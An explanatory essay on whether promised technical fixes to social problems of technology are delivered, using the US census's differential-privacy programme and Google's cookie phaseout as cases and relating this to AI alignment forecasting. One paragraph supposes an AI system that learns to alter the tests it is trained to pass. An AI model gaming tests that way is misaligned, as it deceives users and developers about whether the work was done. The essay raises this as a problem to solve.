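# How often promised technical fixes to technology's social problems are delivered, and what that implies for AI alignment

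## Technical fixes, base rates and the three tests of a promise

In January 2020, Google announced in *Building a more private web* (Chromium Blog, 2020) that it intended to end its Chrome browser's support for third-party cookies within two years. Outside companies use these small files to follow a person from site to site. Chrome still accepts them, and in April 2025 Google vice-president Chavez (2025) announced in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* that the company would not change its approach to them.

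Many companies and public agencies have acknowledged that the way some people use a technology harms others, and have promised to remove the harm by engineering, often by a stated date. How often do they deliver on time? Does the product do what they promised, and does it still exist some years later? The answers bear on the broader forecast that engineers will also solve the problem of artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, which is getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Most of the evidence comes from privacy promises, because firms and agencies made them in public and several of the deadlines have long passed.

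### Technical fixes and social problems

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory for many years, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). A year later, in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), he argued that social problems are hard to solve because so many people have to change. They exist because many individuals behave in ways their society finds unacceptable, and solving them by persuasion means influencing each person's decisions. Engineering problems depend on far fewer decisions. Weinberg wrote that once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison. A technological fix turns a social problem into an engineering one. One of Weinberg's examples, which he credited to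 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, was a safer car that prevents injuries even if people go on driving carelessly or drunk.

Weinberg granted that technical fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold for a time and may then give way, and that they often replace the old social problem with a new one. He also doubted that anyone could say exactly when a social problem was over. It is unclear, for example, how clean city air has to be. Privacy raises the same difficulty, which makes it harder to judge whether a privacy fix succeeded than to establish when it was released.

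A technical fix is an engineered product or method offered as the remedy for a problem that arises from people's incentives, habits or institutions. A socially created technology problem is a harm that comes from how people use, pay for or govern a technology, and not only from a fault in the device or code. A patch can fix a programming error that makes a browser leak saved passwords, but third-party cookies already work as their makers intend. Their harm comes from an advertising business that pays websites and depends on knowing who visits them, so a replacement has to satisfy that business as well as users.

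Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let organisations use data while limiting what the data reveal about individuals. In *Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, Jarmul (2023) describes three that she considers ready for everyday use. Differential privacy adds random noise to published results. Federated learning trains one model across many phones or institutions, which keep their raw data and send back only updates to the model. Google first built it in 2016 to improve predictions on phone keyboards. Encrypted computation runs calculations on data without decrypting them.

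All three offer a way to keep using data without the intrusion. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that this appeals to businesses, which can keep profiting from data while pointing to their compliance, and to regulators, several of whom have published guidance on the tools. Murphy and Shrishak still regard the underlying challenge as a social problem. They object that the tools reduce privacy to confidentiality, the part engineers can write down as a specification.

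### Base rates, and where alignment comes in

Suppose a hospital expects to move to a new records system in eighteen months. The project manager got that estimate by listing the contracts, staff and remaining work and adding up the time. Forecasters call this the inside view, because it starts from the details of the case. A colleague ignores the list and looks up twenty hospitals that have made the same move. Fourteen finished late, so she puts the chance of delay at about 70 per cent. This is the outside view. The twenty hospitals are her reference class, the past cases she judges similar enough to be informative. The base rate is the share of that class with a given outcome, in this case the 70 per cent that finished late.

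The weakness of the outside view is that its estimate depends on the choice of reference class. If six of the twenty hospitals bought the same software as this one, and five of those six finished on time, the colleague could just as well have estimated a 17 per cent chance of delay. The smaller class is a closer match but contains fewer cases, and no formula determines which class to use.

That difficulty is acute for alignment, because nobody has a set of past alignment problems, solved and unsolved, to count. Suppose developers train an AI system to write software that passes a set of tests, and it learns to alter the tests. It then scores well without doing what its user needs. Developers look for engineering remedies, such as better training methods or a second system that monitors the first. Someone might class this problem with the privacy problems for several reasons. The remedy can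 reduce performance, much as noise reduces accuracy, and a company competing for customers has reason to delay it. A remedy that one developer adopts does little about the systems of a developer who declines it. Outsiders also find it hard to tell a working remedy from one that merely looks good in a demonstration. But a system that games its tests looks much more like a faulty device than a cookie does, and engineers have a long record of repairing faulty devices.

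### What differential privacy guarantees

Of the three PETs, differential privacy has the guarantee that is easiest to state exactly, and the dispute over its use in the US census is about what is given up to get that guarantee. In *Differential Privacy*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) use an invented company to show why the method needs noise. The company announces that the average salary of its 25 employees is $500,000, then hires a 26th person, Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Neither average reveals Rick's salary by itself, but anyone who has both can calculate it as 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000. If the company had added a random amount to each average, a reader could not have told how much of the change was due to Rick and how much to the noise.

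The definition puts a ceiling on what anybody can learn from such comparisons. In the form now in common use it reads:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the randomised procedure that turns data into a publication, and S is any set of possible publications. D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, meaning they are identical except that one contains a single person's record that the other lacks. The inequality has to hold for every such pair, in both directions. This means that whatever the office publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing if any one person had stayed out of the data. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

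The founding 2006 paper stated the inequality without δ, and so does its updated version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017). An online teaching chapter also called *Differential Privacy* explains δ as the probability that the clean guarantee fails, and recommends a value far below one divided by the number of people in the data. Some researchers also define neighbours differently, as datasets of equal size in which one person's record has changed. Dwork and colleagues note that a procedure with a given ε under the first convention may have twice that ε under the second. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

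The simplest case is a count of residents, which changes by exactly 1 when one person is added or removed. Dwork and colleagues call the largest change one person can make to a statistic its sensitivity, so the sensitivity of a count is 1. They prove that it is enough to add a random draw from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, or 1/ε for a count. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If a city block has 40 residents, including Ana, the probability density of publishing some number y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − 40|) with her in the data and to e^(−ε|y − 39|) without her. The distances from y to 40 and from y to 39 never differ by more than 1, so the ratio of the two densities never exceeds e^ε, and δ is zero.

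The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, which gives these figures for a block of 40 people and a city of 500,000:

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of the block | Share of the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.4 people | 3.5% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14 people | 35% | 0.003% |

At ε = 0.1 the noise exceeds 30 people about one time in twenty. A city planner would not notice an error of that size in the city's total, but it can change the block's published population from 40 to 10 or 70. Forty is a realistic block size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021) gives a population of more than 331 million and about 8 million census blocks, or roughly 41 people per block. Errors also tend to cancel when a user adds blocks together. If the city consisted of 12,500 such blocks, each with independent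 noise at ε = 0.1, the error in their sum would have a standard deviation of about 1,580 people, or 0.3 per cent of the city's population, compared with 35 per cent for a single block.

A made-up example in the Census Bureau's handbook shows the same thing with five blocks. The noise changes the count of adults in the smallest block from two to four, and the count of children in another from one to minus one. Yet the total number of adults across all five blocks changes only from 196 to 194, an error of 1 per cent. A later processing step removes the negative numbers and makes the totals agree, and the bureau advises users to combine blocks before relying on the counts. It also says that other errors in a census usually matter more than the noise.

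Privacy losses from separate publications add up, so ten counts at ε = 0.1 that all include the same person can reduce that person's privacy as much as one count at ε = 1. An agency that wants to publish thousands of tables must therefore divide a fixed total, which the Census Bureau calls its privacy-loss budget, among them. The mathematics describes how accuracy trades off against privacy but doesn't determine the size of the budget, and Dwork and colleagues describe ε as a parameter "chosen by policy". The technical fix therefore still requires a decision about whose interests should give way, and people can reopen that decision.

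The guarantee also covers less than the word "privacy" suggests. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a study in the early 1950s that finds smoking causes lung cancer. His insurer then raises his premium. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same finding without him. That definition is defensible, though Rick might disagree. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the method relatively mature but lacking in standards, and warns that vendors may overstate the protection by claiming that their software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone.

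### Shipped, worked, lasted

A dated promise is a public statement by a responsible party, with some control over the outcome, that a named fix will be in place by a stated time. Weinberg wrote in 1966 that he had little doubt huge nuclear desalting plants would spring up on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. His laboratory was working on the technology, but governments would have to decide to build the plants, so his statement is better read as a forecast than a promise.

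Each promise then faces three tests. The fix shipped if the party released it by the date, worked if it achieved the party's stated aim, and lasted if it was still in force years later. A fix can pass one test and fail another. The Census Bureau's use of differential privacy shipped with the 2020 census data but did not last. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned all "noise infusion" from the bureau's statistics, as Desfontaines (2026) reports in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. Apple designed a system to detect images of child sexual abuse partly on its customers' own devices, and according to Murphy and Shrishak the design met its own specification. Apple abandoned it before release, after critics warned of false matches and of governments using it for surveillance.

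The second test leaves the most room for bias, because a judge can pass nearly any product by reducing the aim to the specification, or fail it by stretching the aim to cover everything that privacy might mean. Federated learning meets the aim of keeping raw data on the phone, but on its own it doesn't ensure that nobody can find out what the phone's owner typed, since the model updates can contain enough information to guess the original data with high accuracy, as Fioretto and colleagues explain. The fairest standard is the aim as the party publicly stated it when it made the promise. Wider criticisms, such as Murphy and Shrishak's, deserve a separate note. For the third test, the age of the fix belongs beside the verdict, because a product released in 2024 has had much less time to fail than one from 2016.

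Google said in 2020 that it would phase out the cookies "once" the replacements had met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers and it had built tools against workarounds. It then added, "Our intention is to do this within two years." Anyone predicting in 2020 whether the cookies would be gone by 2022 had to allow for the chance that these conditions would not be met. For forecasting, a conditional promise with a date therefore counts like any other, and an unmet condition counts as a failure to ship, even though Google arguably broke no promise because the conditions never came about. Conditional promises are labelled so that a sceptical reader can exclude them and see whether the rate changes.

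Moving deadlines need a firm rule because the result can depend on which dates are counted. A project that misses its first date, announces three new ones and delivers on the last has kept one promise out of four if every date counts, but has a perfect record if only the last one does. A fix counts as on time only if it shipped by the first public date, even if the party revised that date before it fell due, because a forecaster needs to know how far to trust an announcement on the day it appears. If the fix ships later, the delay is recorded in months or years.

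Some fixes are delivered only in part. In October 2025 Google retired most of the tools it had hoped would replace the cookies that can track people across sites, citing low adoption, but it kept a few (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). One of these, CHIPS, gives an outside company a separate cookie for each site on which it appears, so that the cookie cannot link a person's visits to different sites. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found such cookies on half of the 10,000 popular sites it examined, but 75 per cent still used the older kind. CHIPS does the narrow job it was designed for, but cross-site tracking continues. Such cases should have their own category, "reduced", and count as a kept promise only if the surviving part achieves the aim first announced.

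A promise whose date has not come is pending, and counts as neither kept nor broken. Setting a new date does not make a missed promise pending again, because only the first date counts. Suppose the makers of ten promises have kept three and broken four, and the other three are pending. The share kept so far is three in seven, or 43 per cent, and once the last dates have passed it will be between 30 and 60 per cent.

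## Schedules for differential privacy in the US census

The US Census Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008 and adopted it for the 2020 census. In June 2026, it lost permission to use it in new publications. The bureau met some of its deadlines, missed others, and never released one of the systems it had planned. COVID-19 reached the United States just as the 2020 count began, so we can't tell from a table's lateness alone whether the pandemic or the privacy system delayed it.

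### The legal duty and the older methods

Census answers were not always secret. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022) recounts that US marshals had to post early census results in the town square so that neighbours could spot mistakes. This made people wary of answering, and from 1850 the government kept most individual records from the public. A 1929 act forbade any publication "whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual can be identified". Congress put the rule in Title 13 of the US Code in 1954, and everyone who works at the bureau swears a lifetime oath to uphold it. Congress can suspend the rule, as it did in the Second World War, when officials used census data to help intern Japanese Americans.

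Starting with the 1970 census, the bureau protected people's privacy by withholding whole tables, rounding figures and grouping the oldest ages together. With these methods, it could publish little about small areas or small populations. For the 1990 census, under pressure to publish figures for every block in the country, it also began to alter the data. Its main technique was swapping, in which staff exchange the record of an unusual household with that of a household nearby. If a rural block has a single Korean household, the published tables may place it a few miles away, so a reader cannot be sure where the household is.

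Swapping had two weaknesses. First, the bureau had to keep the details secret because anyone who knew them could partly undo the protection, so users could not tell how much swapping had distorted their results. Second, computer scientists proved in 2003 that anyone with enough statistics about a database can reconstruct it, and the bureau publishes billions of statistics. Some of the bureau's leaders already worried about this before the 2010 census, but they had no time to build a replacement and went ahead, in boyd and Sarathy's words, "relying heavily on swapping and public ignorance".

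Afterwards the bureau recruited John Abowd, a Cornell economist, as chief scientist and had him test whether an attacker could rebuild the confidential 2010 records from the published tables. The results persuaded the bureau's policy committee to look for stronger protection, and in 2018 the bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census, which left little time to prepare. Bureau officials wrote in an April 2022 post, *2020 Census Data Products*, that they had confirmed the weakness only three years before the census, and that the replacement was the first major change to their methods in three decades.

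### How the 2020 system works

The bureau calls its main program the TopDown Algorithm because it works from the nation down to the block. Before it runs, a committee of senior career officials sets the privacy-loss budget. For the redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts, the committee chose an ε of 17.14 for the file on people and 2.47 for the file on housing units, with δ at one in ten billion. An ε of 17.14 allows the probability of a given publication to change by a factor of about 28 million when one person's record changes, so the worst-case guarantee for the file as a whole is weak. But any single table receives only a small part of the budget, and an attacker would have to combine many tables to approach that limit.

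The committee then divides the budget among levels of geography and among tables. In the file on people, about 35 per cent went to states, about 31 per cent to groups of neighbouring blocks and 4 per cent to individual blocks. The rest went to the nation, counties and census tracts (areas of a few thousand people). The small share for individual blocks makes their counts noisy, which the bureau could tolerate because most users add blocks together.

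Next, the program calculates the counts in each table from the confidential records and adds a random whole number to each one. It draws these numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, which produces very large errors less often than the Laplace distribution. The resulting counts are private, but some are negative, and the counts for a state's counties don't add up to the count for the state.

The last stage removes these oddities. The program finds the set of non-negative whole numbers closest to the noisy figures for the nation, then divides the national figures among the states, the states' among their counties, and so on down to the blocks. Suppose it has already assigned 100 people to an area with three blocks, whose true populations are 60, 38 and 2 and whose noisy counts are 61, 45 and −4. The closest non-negative whole numbers that add up to 100 are 58, 42 and 0. This step causes no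 further loss of privacy, because it uses only the noisy figures. But it can distort the counts for small places, because when it raises negative counts to zero it has to lower others to keep the total the same.

The bureau left a few totals exact: the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of occupied dormitories, prisons, nursing homes and similar facilities in each block. In 2010 it had also kept the population of every block exact, because it swapped only households of the same size. Mapmakers build districts of nearly equal population out of blocks, so losing exact block populations affected them directly.

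### Promised and actual dates

The bureau released its first product using differential privacy in 2008, long before it applied the method to the census. This was OnTheMap, an online tool showing where people live and work, and Abowd was in charge of its confidentiality protection. It appeared about two years after researchers first described differential privacy, and it let the bureau publish commuting data that it had never released before. Users therefore gained new data and had no older figures to compare it with. The census, however, already had many users. According to boyd and Sarathy, many of them reacted to the 2018 announcement with disbelief that the bureau would alter its data at all, although it had been doing so since 1990.

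The census products followed over more than three years:

| Product | First date set | Released | Nearest equivalent after the 2010 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| State populations (no noise) | 31 December 2020, by law | April 2021 | December 2010 |
| Redistricting data | 1 April 2021, by law | August 2021 | February–March 2011 |
| Demographic Profile and main demographic file | 2022, tentatively | May 2023 | May–August 2011 |
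| Detailed file A: population, age and sex of detailed ethnic and tribal groups | August 2023 | September 2023 | December 2011–April 2012 |
| Detailed file B: household type and home ownership for the same groups | September 2024 | August 2024 | December 2011–April 2012 |
| Supplemental file: people by type of household | September 2024 | September 2024 | June–August 2011 |

The dates for the main demographic file and for detailed file A come from the Census Bureau's *Next 2020 Census Data Products to be Released in 2023* (2022). In that announcement, the bureau moved the main file from 2022 to 2023 and split the single detailed file into three, so that users who wanted population counts for groups such as Lebanese Americans or the Navajo Nation would not have to wait for the harder tables. The bureau set no dates for the other two parts until May 2023. This makes the record look slightly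 better than it should, because the bureau chose the September 2024 deadlines only sixteen months ahead, when it knew far more about the work than it had in 2018.

The supplemental file also shrank. Its tables combine facts about people with facts about their households, such as the number of children living with married parents. The bureau had proposed to publish some of them for counties, towns and tracts. In May 2023 the Census Bureau (2023) limited the tables to the nation and the states, because its system could not both protect people in smaller areas and meet the bureau's quality standards.

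The American Community Survey (ACS) goes to a sample of households every year and is the only source of local figures on most of its subjects, including income, education and language. The Census Bureau said in 2018 that it would eventually extend differential privacy to the survey, and in 2019 that this would not happen before 2025. Some accounts treat this as a broken promise for 2025, but 2025 was the earliest date, not a deadline. In December 2022, the bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Protections for the American Community Survey* said that "the science does not yet exist" for a comprehensive solution, that development would continue beyond 2025, and that some other method with a formal guarantee might suit the survey better.

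The difficulty was technical as well as administrative. The ACS chooses its sample in several stages, and in 2019 the bureau had given that complexity as the reason for waiting. Its researchers turned to a more modest project, creating a set of artificial individual records that analysts could explore before asking the bureau to check their results against the real data.

### What caused the delays

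In April 2022 the bureau blamed the late census files "largely" on the pandemic's effects on data collection, and partly on the need for accurate processing and confidentiality. In its press release of the same day, it mentioned extra processing time and the new confidentiality protections, but not COVID-19.

Comparing the redistricting data with the state populations roughly separates the causes of delay. The bureau delivered the state populations almost four months after the legal deadline, and the privacy system could not have delayed them because they contained no noise. The redistricting data came a little over four months late. The pandemic and the processing problems it caused can therefore account for nearly all of that delay, which leaves perhaps two or three weeks for other causes, including differential privacy.

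The bureau took almost 38 months from Census Day to finish publishing the main demographic file for the 2020 census, whereas it had finished publishing the 2010 equivalent within 17 months. If the pandemic directly caused about four months of the delay, as the state totals suggest, some 17 months of the difference remain.

Part of that remainder was an indirect effect of the pandemic. The bureau had planned to protect the redistricting and demographic files together, dividing one budget between them. When the count ran late, it rushed out the redistricting data first and had to redesign the rest of the process, which added work and time. Another part came from consultation. Each round of test data, in which the bureau ran 2010 records through the new system and asked users what had gone wrong, added several months. Users sent in more than 2,000 comments, which the bureau credits with material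 improvements. It would presumably have needed much less of this work if it had kept swapping, so attributing the delays "largely" to COVID-19 seems fair for the first but somewhat overstated for the second.

### Lawsuits and the 2026 ban

Political opposition began before the first release. Republican officials in Alabama sued in 2021 to block the new system, but the case ended that September, a month after the redistricting data came out. According to boyd and Sarathy, the same lawyers and experts then sued for documents about how the bureau counted people in dormitories, prisons and similar places, and differential privacy became a central topic in that case too. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by the presidential adviser Stephen Miller, challenged the system and demanded new 2020 results. A three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late, according to Michigan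 Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report from June 2026. The group refiled, and the case continued as a challenge to another of the bureau's statistical techniques.

None of these suits stopped the method, and the bureau kept planning to use it. For the 2030 census, its staff compared ten ways of protecting block populations, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping, against seven principles such as transparency and feasibility. They agreed that noise with a formal privacy guarantee was best. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* (2025) reports that the policy committee adopted that choice. The bureau has since marked the announcement as out of date.

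On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Census Bureau, signed Department Administrative Order 216-26. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans noise infusion and requires staff to prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or merging groups. Staff may withhold figures only as a last resort. The rules also apply to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and they took effect the day the order was signed. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the department gave the public no opportunity to comment.

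The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset. In August the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* confirmed that the bureau takes this to include record swapping and synthetic data. The bureau therefore cannot return to the methods it used in 1990, 2000 or 2010. The department could have replaced the 2020 system with the previous method if it had objected only to differential privacy. Instead, it banned that method too and required methods that the bureau had supplemented decades earlier because they left too little to publish about small places.

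The ban also disrupted the ACS, which used older kinds of noise and had never adopted differential privacy. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) left open the release date of the survey's one-year estimates for 2025 while it looked for methods that complied with the ban. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to complain of an indefinite delay.

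Data already published, including the 2020 census, remain unchanged. The bureau now plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to move the ACS fully to the permitted methods by 2029. At a conference in August, its leaders said they would discontinue no products and would use public feedback on the trial data to inform decisions in 2028, as Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but it would take office in January 2029, after the bureau expects to have made those decisions.

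### Accuracy, trust and the brewery example

The department justifies the ban on grounds of accuracy and trust. The order makes accurate and objective information a primary goal, and the bureau's acting director, George Cook, said in August that the department wanted the bureau to publish "more or less what it's collected". A department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's products. NPR asked for specific examples but received none.

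The argument about trust has some merit. Boyd and Sarathy found in interviews and fieldwork that the move to differential privacy had weakened users' confidence in both the data and the bureau, though they attribute this partly to users' mistaken belief that earlier censuses were exact. A supporter of the order can also point out that readers can see when the bureau has merged two age groups or left a cell empty, but can't see the error in a particular noisy number. Differential privacy allows the bureau to publish the typical size of the errors, which swapping did not, but many people would still prefer a visible gap to a precise-looking figure that may be wrong.

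The argument about accuracy is weaker, because coarsening causes errors of its own. If the bureau rounds a block of 44 people to the nearest ten, it publishes 40 and is off by 4. Laplace noise with an ε of 1 would be off by more than 3 only about one time in twenty. With an ε of 0.1, though, the noise would be off by more than 5, the largest error this rounding can cause, about three times in five. Which method is more accurate depends on how strong the noise is and how coarse the rounding is.

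Title 13 narrows the choice further, because it still forbids the bureau to publish figures that identify people. The bureau's leaders said in August that they had not changed how they interpret that duty. If the bureau must protect confidentiality as before and cannot add noise, it has to publish less detail. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users warns that neighbourhoods and rural communities stand to lose most, and that even critics of the 2020 method are worried about the order.

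Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, makes the most detailed case against it. In Dwork (2026), *An American privacy emergency*, which Abowd and five other researchers also signed, she argues that coarsening can destroy detail and still fail to protect anyone. Her example concerns a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid identifying a business, the bureau publishes only totals that cover two companies each. With invented staff numbers, the companies look like this:

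| | Brewery | Bottler | Published total for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 (publicly owned) | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 20 | 8 (publicly owned) | 28 |
| Published total for the industry | 32 | 13 | |

The bureau also publishes the total for the two publicly owned companies, which is 20. Adding this to the 32 brewery workers gives 52, which counts the North Bend brewery's employees twice and each South Bend company's once. Subtracting South Bend's total of 28 leaves 24, which is twice the North Bend brewery's workforce, so the brewery has 12 employees. Subtraction then gives the figures for the other three companies. If the bureau had added noise and published 34, 19 and 31 instead of 32, 20 and 28, the same calculation would have given 11, and the reader could not have known how far off that was.

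The example proves that merging categories is not enough by itself. It does not establish the stronger claim by Dwork and her co-signers that the problem cannot be fixed. If the bureau withheld only the total for publicly owned companies, a reader could work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 4 and 17 employees. That fix is easy to find in a county with four companies. In a census with billions of published figures, staff would have to find every combination that reveals someone's information, and would probably have to withhold a lot to be safe.

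The signers also attribute the order to politics. They quote a think tank founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. The order doesn't mention citizenship, and Abowd and Dwork have a stake in a method they built and promoted. But the department has not published a technical assessment to counter the bureau's comparison of ten methods, which is a serious gap in its case on accuracy.

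Michael Hawes, a bureau official who chaired the August session, called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart, head of the Data Foundation, a Washington research group, argued there that the bureau's staff had long presented the choice of ε, one such decision, as a technical matter. Politicians with different priorities could still reopen that decision, and one signature was enough to end the programme.

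### Developments since September 2026

The delay to the ACS was shorter than its users had feared. The bureau published the one-year estimates on 29 October, and CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) identifies them as the survey's first release under the new policy. They came about seven weeks later in the year than the previous set, which the Delaware Office of State Planning Coordination's *American Community Survey Release Dates* (2025) lists for 11 September 2025. As usual, they cover places with at least 65,000 people, with a shorter set of tables for places above 20,000. Large places are the easiest to protect without noise, so the release is a mild test of the new methods.

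The five-year estimates are a harder case because they combine several years of answers to cover much smaller places. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027. The previous set also appeared in January, but only because a government shutdown had delayed it. The bureau may reuse internal records to which it had already added noise, so the January figures will still contain some noise. It expects the first five-year file that fully complies with the order to come out in 2029.

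The argument over the 2030 census now covers which questions to ask as well as how to protect the answers. In September the administration proposed dropping the questions on race and ethnicity and leaving out noncitizens without green cards, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. The Association of Public Data Users had complained in August that officials were using the order to justify removing demographic information from the census.

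### The three tests, product by product

| Product | Shipped by the first date? | Worked? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnTheMap | No dated promise | Yes | Yes, 18 years so far |
| Redistricting data | No, four months late | Usable; accuracy disputed | Method banned after five years |
| Demographic Profile and main file | No, at least five months late | Release alone does not settle it | Method banned after three years |
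| Detailed file A | No, one month late | Release alone does not settle it | Method banned after three years |
| Detailed file B | Yes | Release alone does not settle it | Method banned after two years |
| Supplemental file | Reduced | Only for the nation and states | Method banned after two years |
| American Community Survey | No dated promise | Never released | Never released |
| 2030 census | Pending | Pending | Barred unless the order changes |

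The redistricting data fail the first test because the pandemic delayed them from April to August 2021. That may seem harsh on the engineers, but anyone who had planned around the April date still had to wait. The bureau did keep its promise about the method, since it said in 2018 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census and then used it. On the second test, the bureau's aim was to protect people's answers while keeping the statistics usable. States across the country drew their districts from the data, which many users had predicted would be impossible. That is evidence that the data were useful, though states had little choice but to use them, and it doesn't measure how accurate the figures were or how well they resisted attack.

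The bureau released the supplemental file on time, but without the tables for counties, towns and tracts that it had first proposed. This does not count as a kept promise, because the bureau had planned those tables for local users, and the remaining ones do not help them.

OnTheMap has lasted longest, most recently because of the bureau's agreements with states. The states voluntarily supply the unemployment insurance records it uses, and about a dozen of their agreements require noise. The bureau treats all the products built on those records as one, so it will keep adding noise to all of them until the states agree to new terms.

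## Schedules for replacing tracking cookies

The Census Bureau lost its privacy method because a cabinet secretary had authority over it. Google, which controls Chrome, had no such superior and could have switched off third-party cookies in any update. In January 2020 it set a two-year target for doing so, but it postponed the change three times and gave it up in July 2024. At first the replacement tools were late, but by the end the larger obstacle was a dispute over who would profit from a more private web.

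### How a third-party cookie follows someone

Suppose Maya opens a news site that carries an advertisement from AdCo, an invented company. Her browser fetches the advertisement from AdCo's server, which also sends a cookie containing an identification number, say 8841. From then on, the browser returns that number whenever it fetches anything from AdCo. That evening Maya looks at walking boots on a shop's site that also contains AdCo's code, and AdCo receives 8841 again. AdCo now knows that the same browser visited both sites, so it can show her the boots on the news site the next morning without knowing her name.

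The news site can also set its own cookie, called a first-party cookie, but gets it back only when Maya returns to that site. In 2020 Chrome began to withhold third-party cookies unless their makers had labelled them for use across sites. Google reported in Chromium Blog's *Progress on Privacy Sandbox and building a more private web* (2020) that 99.9 per cent of registered domains did not need them. The other 0.1 per cent include the advertising companies that much of the web depends on for income.

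When the boot shop pays for its advertisement, the companies that run the bidding take their fees and the news site gets the rest. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated in its *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) that Google's buying tools handled 50 to 60 per cent of the value of advertisements bought through such tools, and that its selling tools had a similar share. Google also ran at least 90 per cent of ad serving, which makes the final choice of advertisement.

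Google made money from third-party cookies, but it depended on them less than its rivals did because it also sells advertising on its search engine and on YouTube, where it can recognise people by their Google accounts. In one Google trial, publishers that lost the cookies while their competitors kept them earned about 70 per cent less per page view in the short run.

### What Google offered instead

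In August 2019 Google proposed the Privacy Sandbox, a plan to move ad selection and measurement from companies' servers into the browser. Companies would get limited information about a user instead of an identifier that tracked the user across websites. The most important tools for advertisers were Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting.

Topics was Google's second attempt at advertising based on interests. The first, FLoC, sorted people with similar browsing habits into numbered groups. Google dropped it in early 2022, after digital rights campaigners warned that it would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting, according to Fortune (2024). With Topics, the browser matches the sites Maya visits to a public list of interests, initially 350, and works out her top five each week. An advertising company that asks about her gets at most three interests, one from each of the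 past three weeks, and the browser occasionally substitutes a random one.

Google estimated that one topic conveys about 8 bits of information, compared with 16 for a FLoC group. If all groups were the same size, 8 bits would divide 65 million people into 256 groups of about 250,000, and 16 bits into 65,536 groups of about 1,000. A company that collects a user's topics over many weeks can narrow the groups down, and Grib and colleagues cite several studies that found this could re-identify some users.

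Protected Audience was for cases like the boots. While Maya is on the shop's site, the shop can ask her browser to put her in a group such as "looked at boots" and to store a short program that calculates how much to bid to show her an advertisement. When she later opens the news site, her browser runs an auction among its stored groups, using the publisher's rules for picking a winner, and shows the winning advertisement in a sealed frame whose contents the news site cannot read. In principle, this prevents the news site from learning about the boots and the shop from learning what Maya was reading. The design also required bidders to load information in advance onto a "trusted" server. When the CMA described the design in 2022, Google had not yet worked out how to guarantee that such a server could be trusted, so bidders would use their own servers at first.

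Attribution Reporting was meant to measure whether an advertisement led to a sale. The browser recorded Maya's click and any later purchase, and matched the two itself. After a delay, it sent a report that did not identify her. In a certain share of cases, the report contained random data instead of the real result.

Suppose this share is 10 per cent, an invented figure, and that a random report is equally likely to be "sale" or "no sale". If 1,000 people click and 50 of them buy, the shop can expect 95 reported sales, 45 from true reports and 50 from random ones. Because the shop knows the rate, it can subtract the 50 expected random sales and divide by 0.9 to estimate the true number, with a typical error of about 8. As in the census, the error is proportionally larger for small counts. For a shop with 100 clicks and 5 sales, it is typically about 2.4, or nearly half the shop's sales.

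### Google's changing deadlines

The August 2019 proposals had no date. Google's later posts set out these plans:

| Announced | Plan for third-party cookies | Reason Google gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove them within two years, under stated conditions | Users wanted more privacy, and blocking cookies without a replacement would encourage covert tracking |
| June 2021 | Remove them between mid-2023 and late 2023 | Regulators, publishers and advertisers needed time to discuss the tools and switch to them |
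| July 2022 | Begin removal in the second half of 2024 | Companies wanted longer to test the tools |
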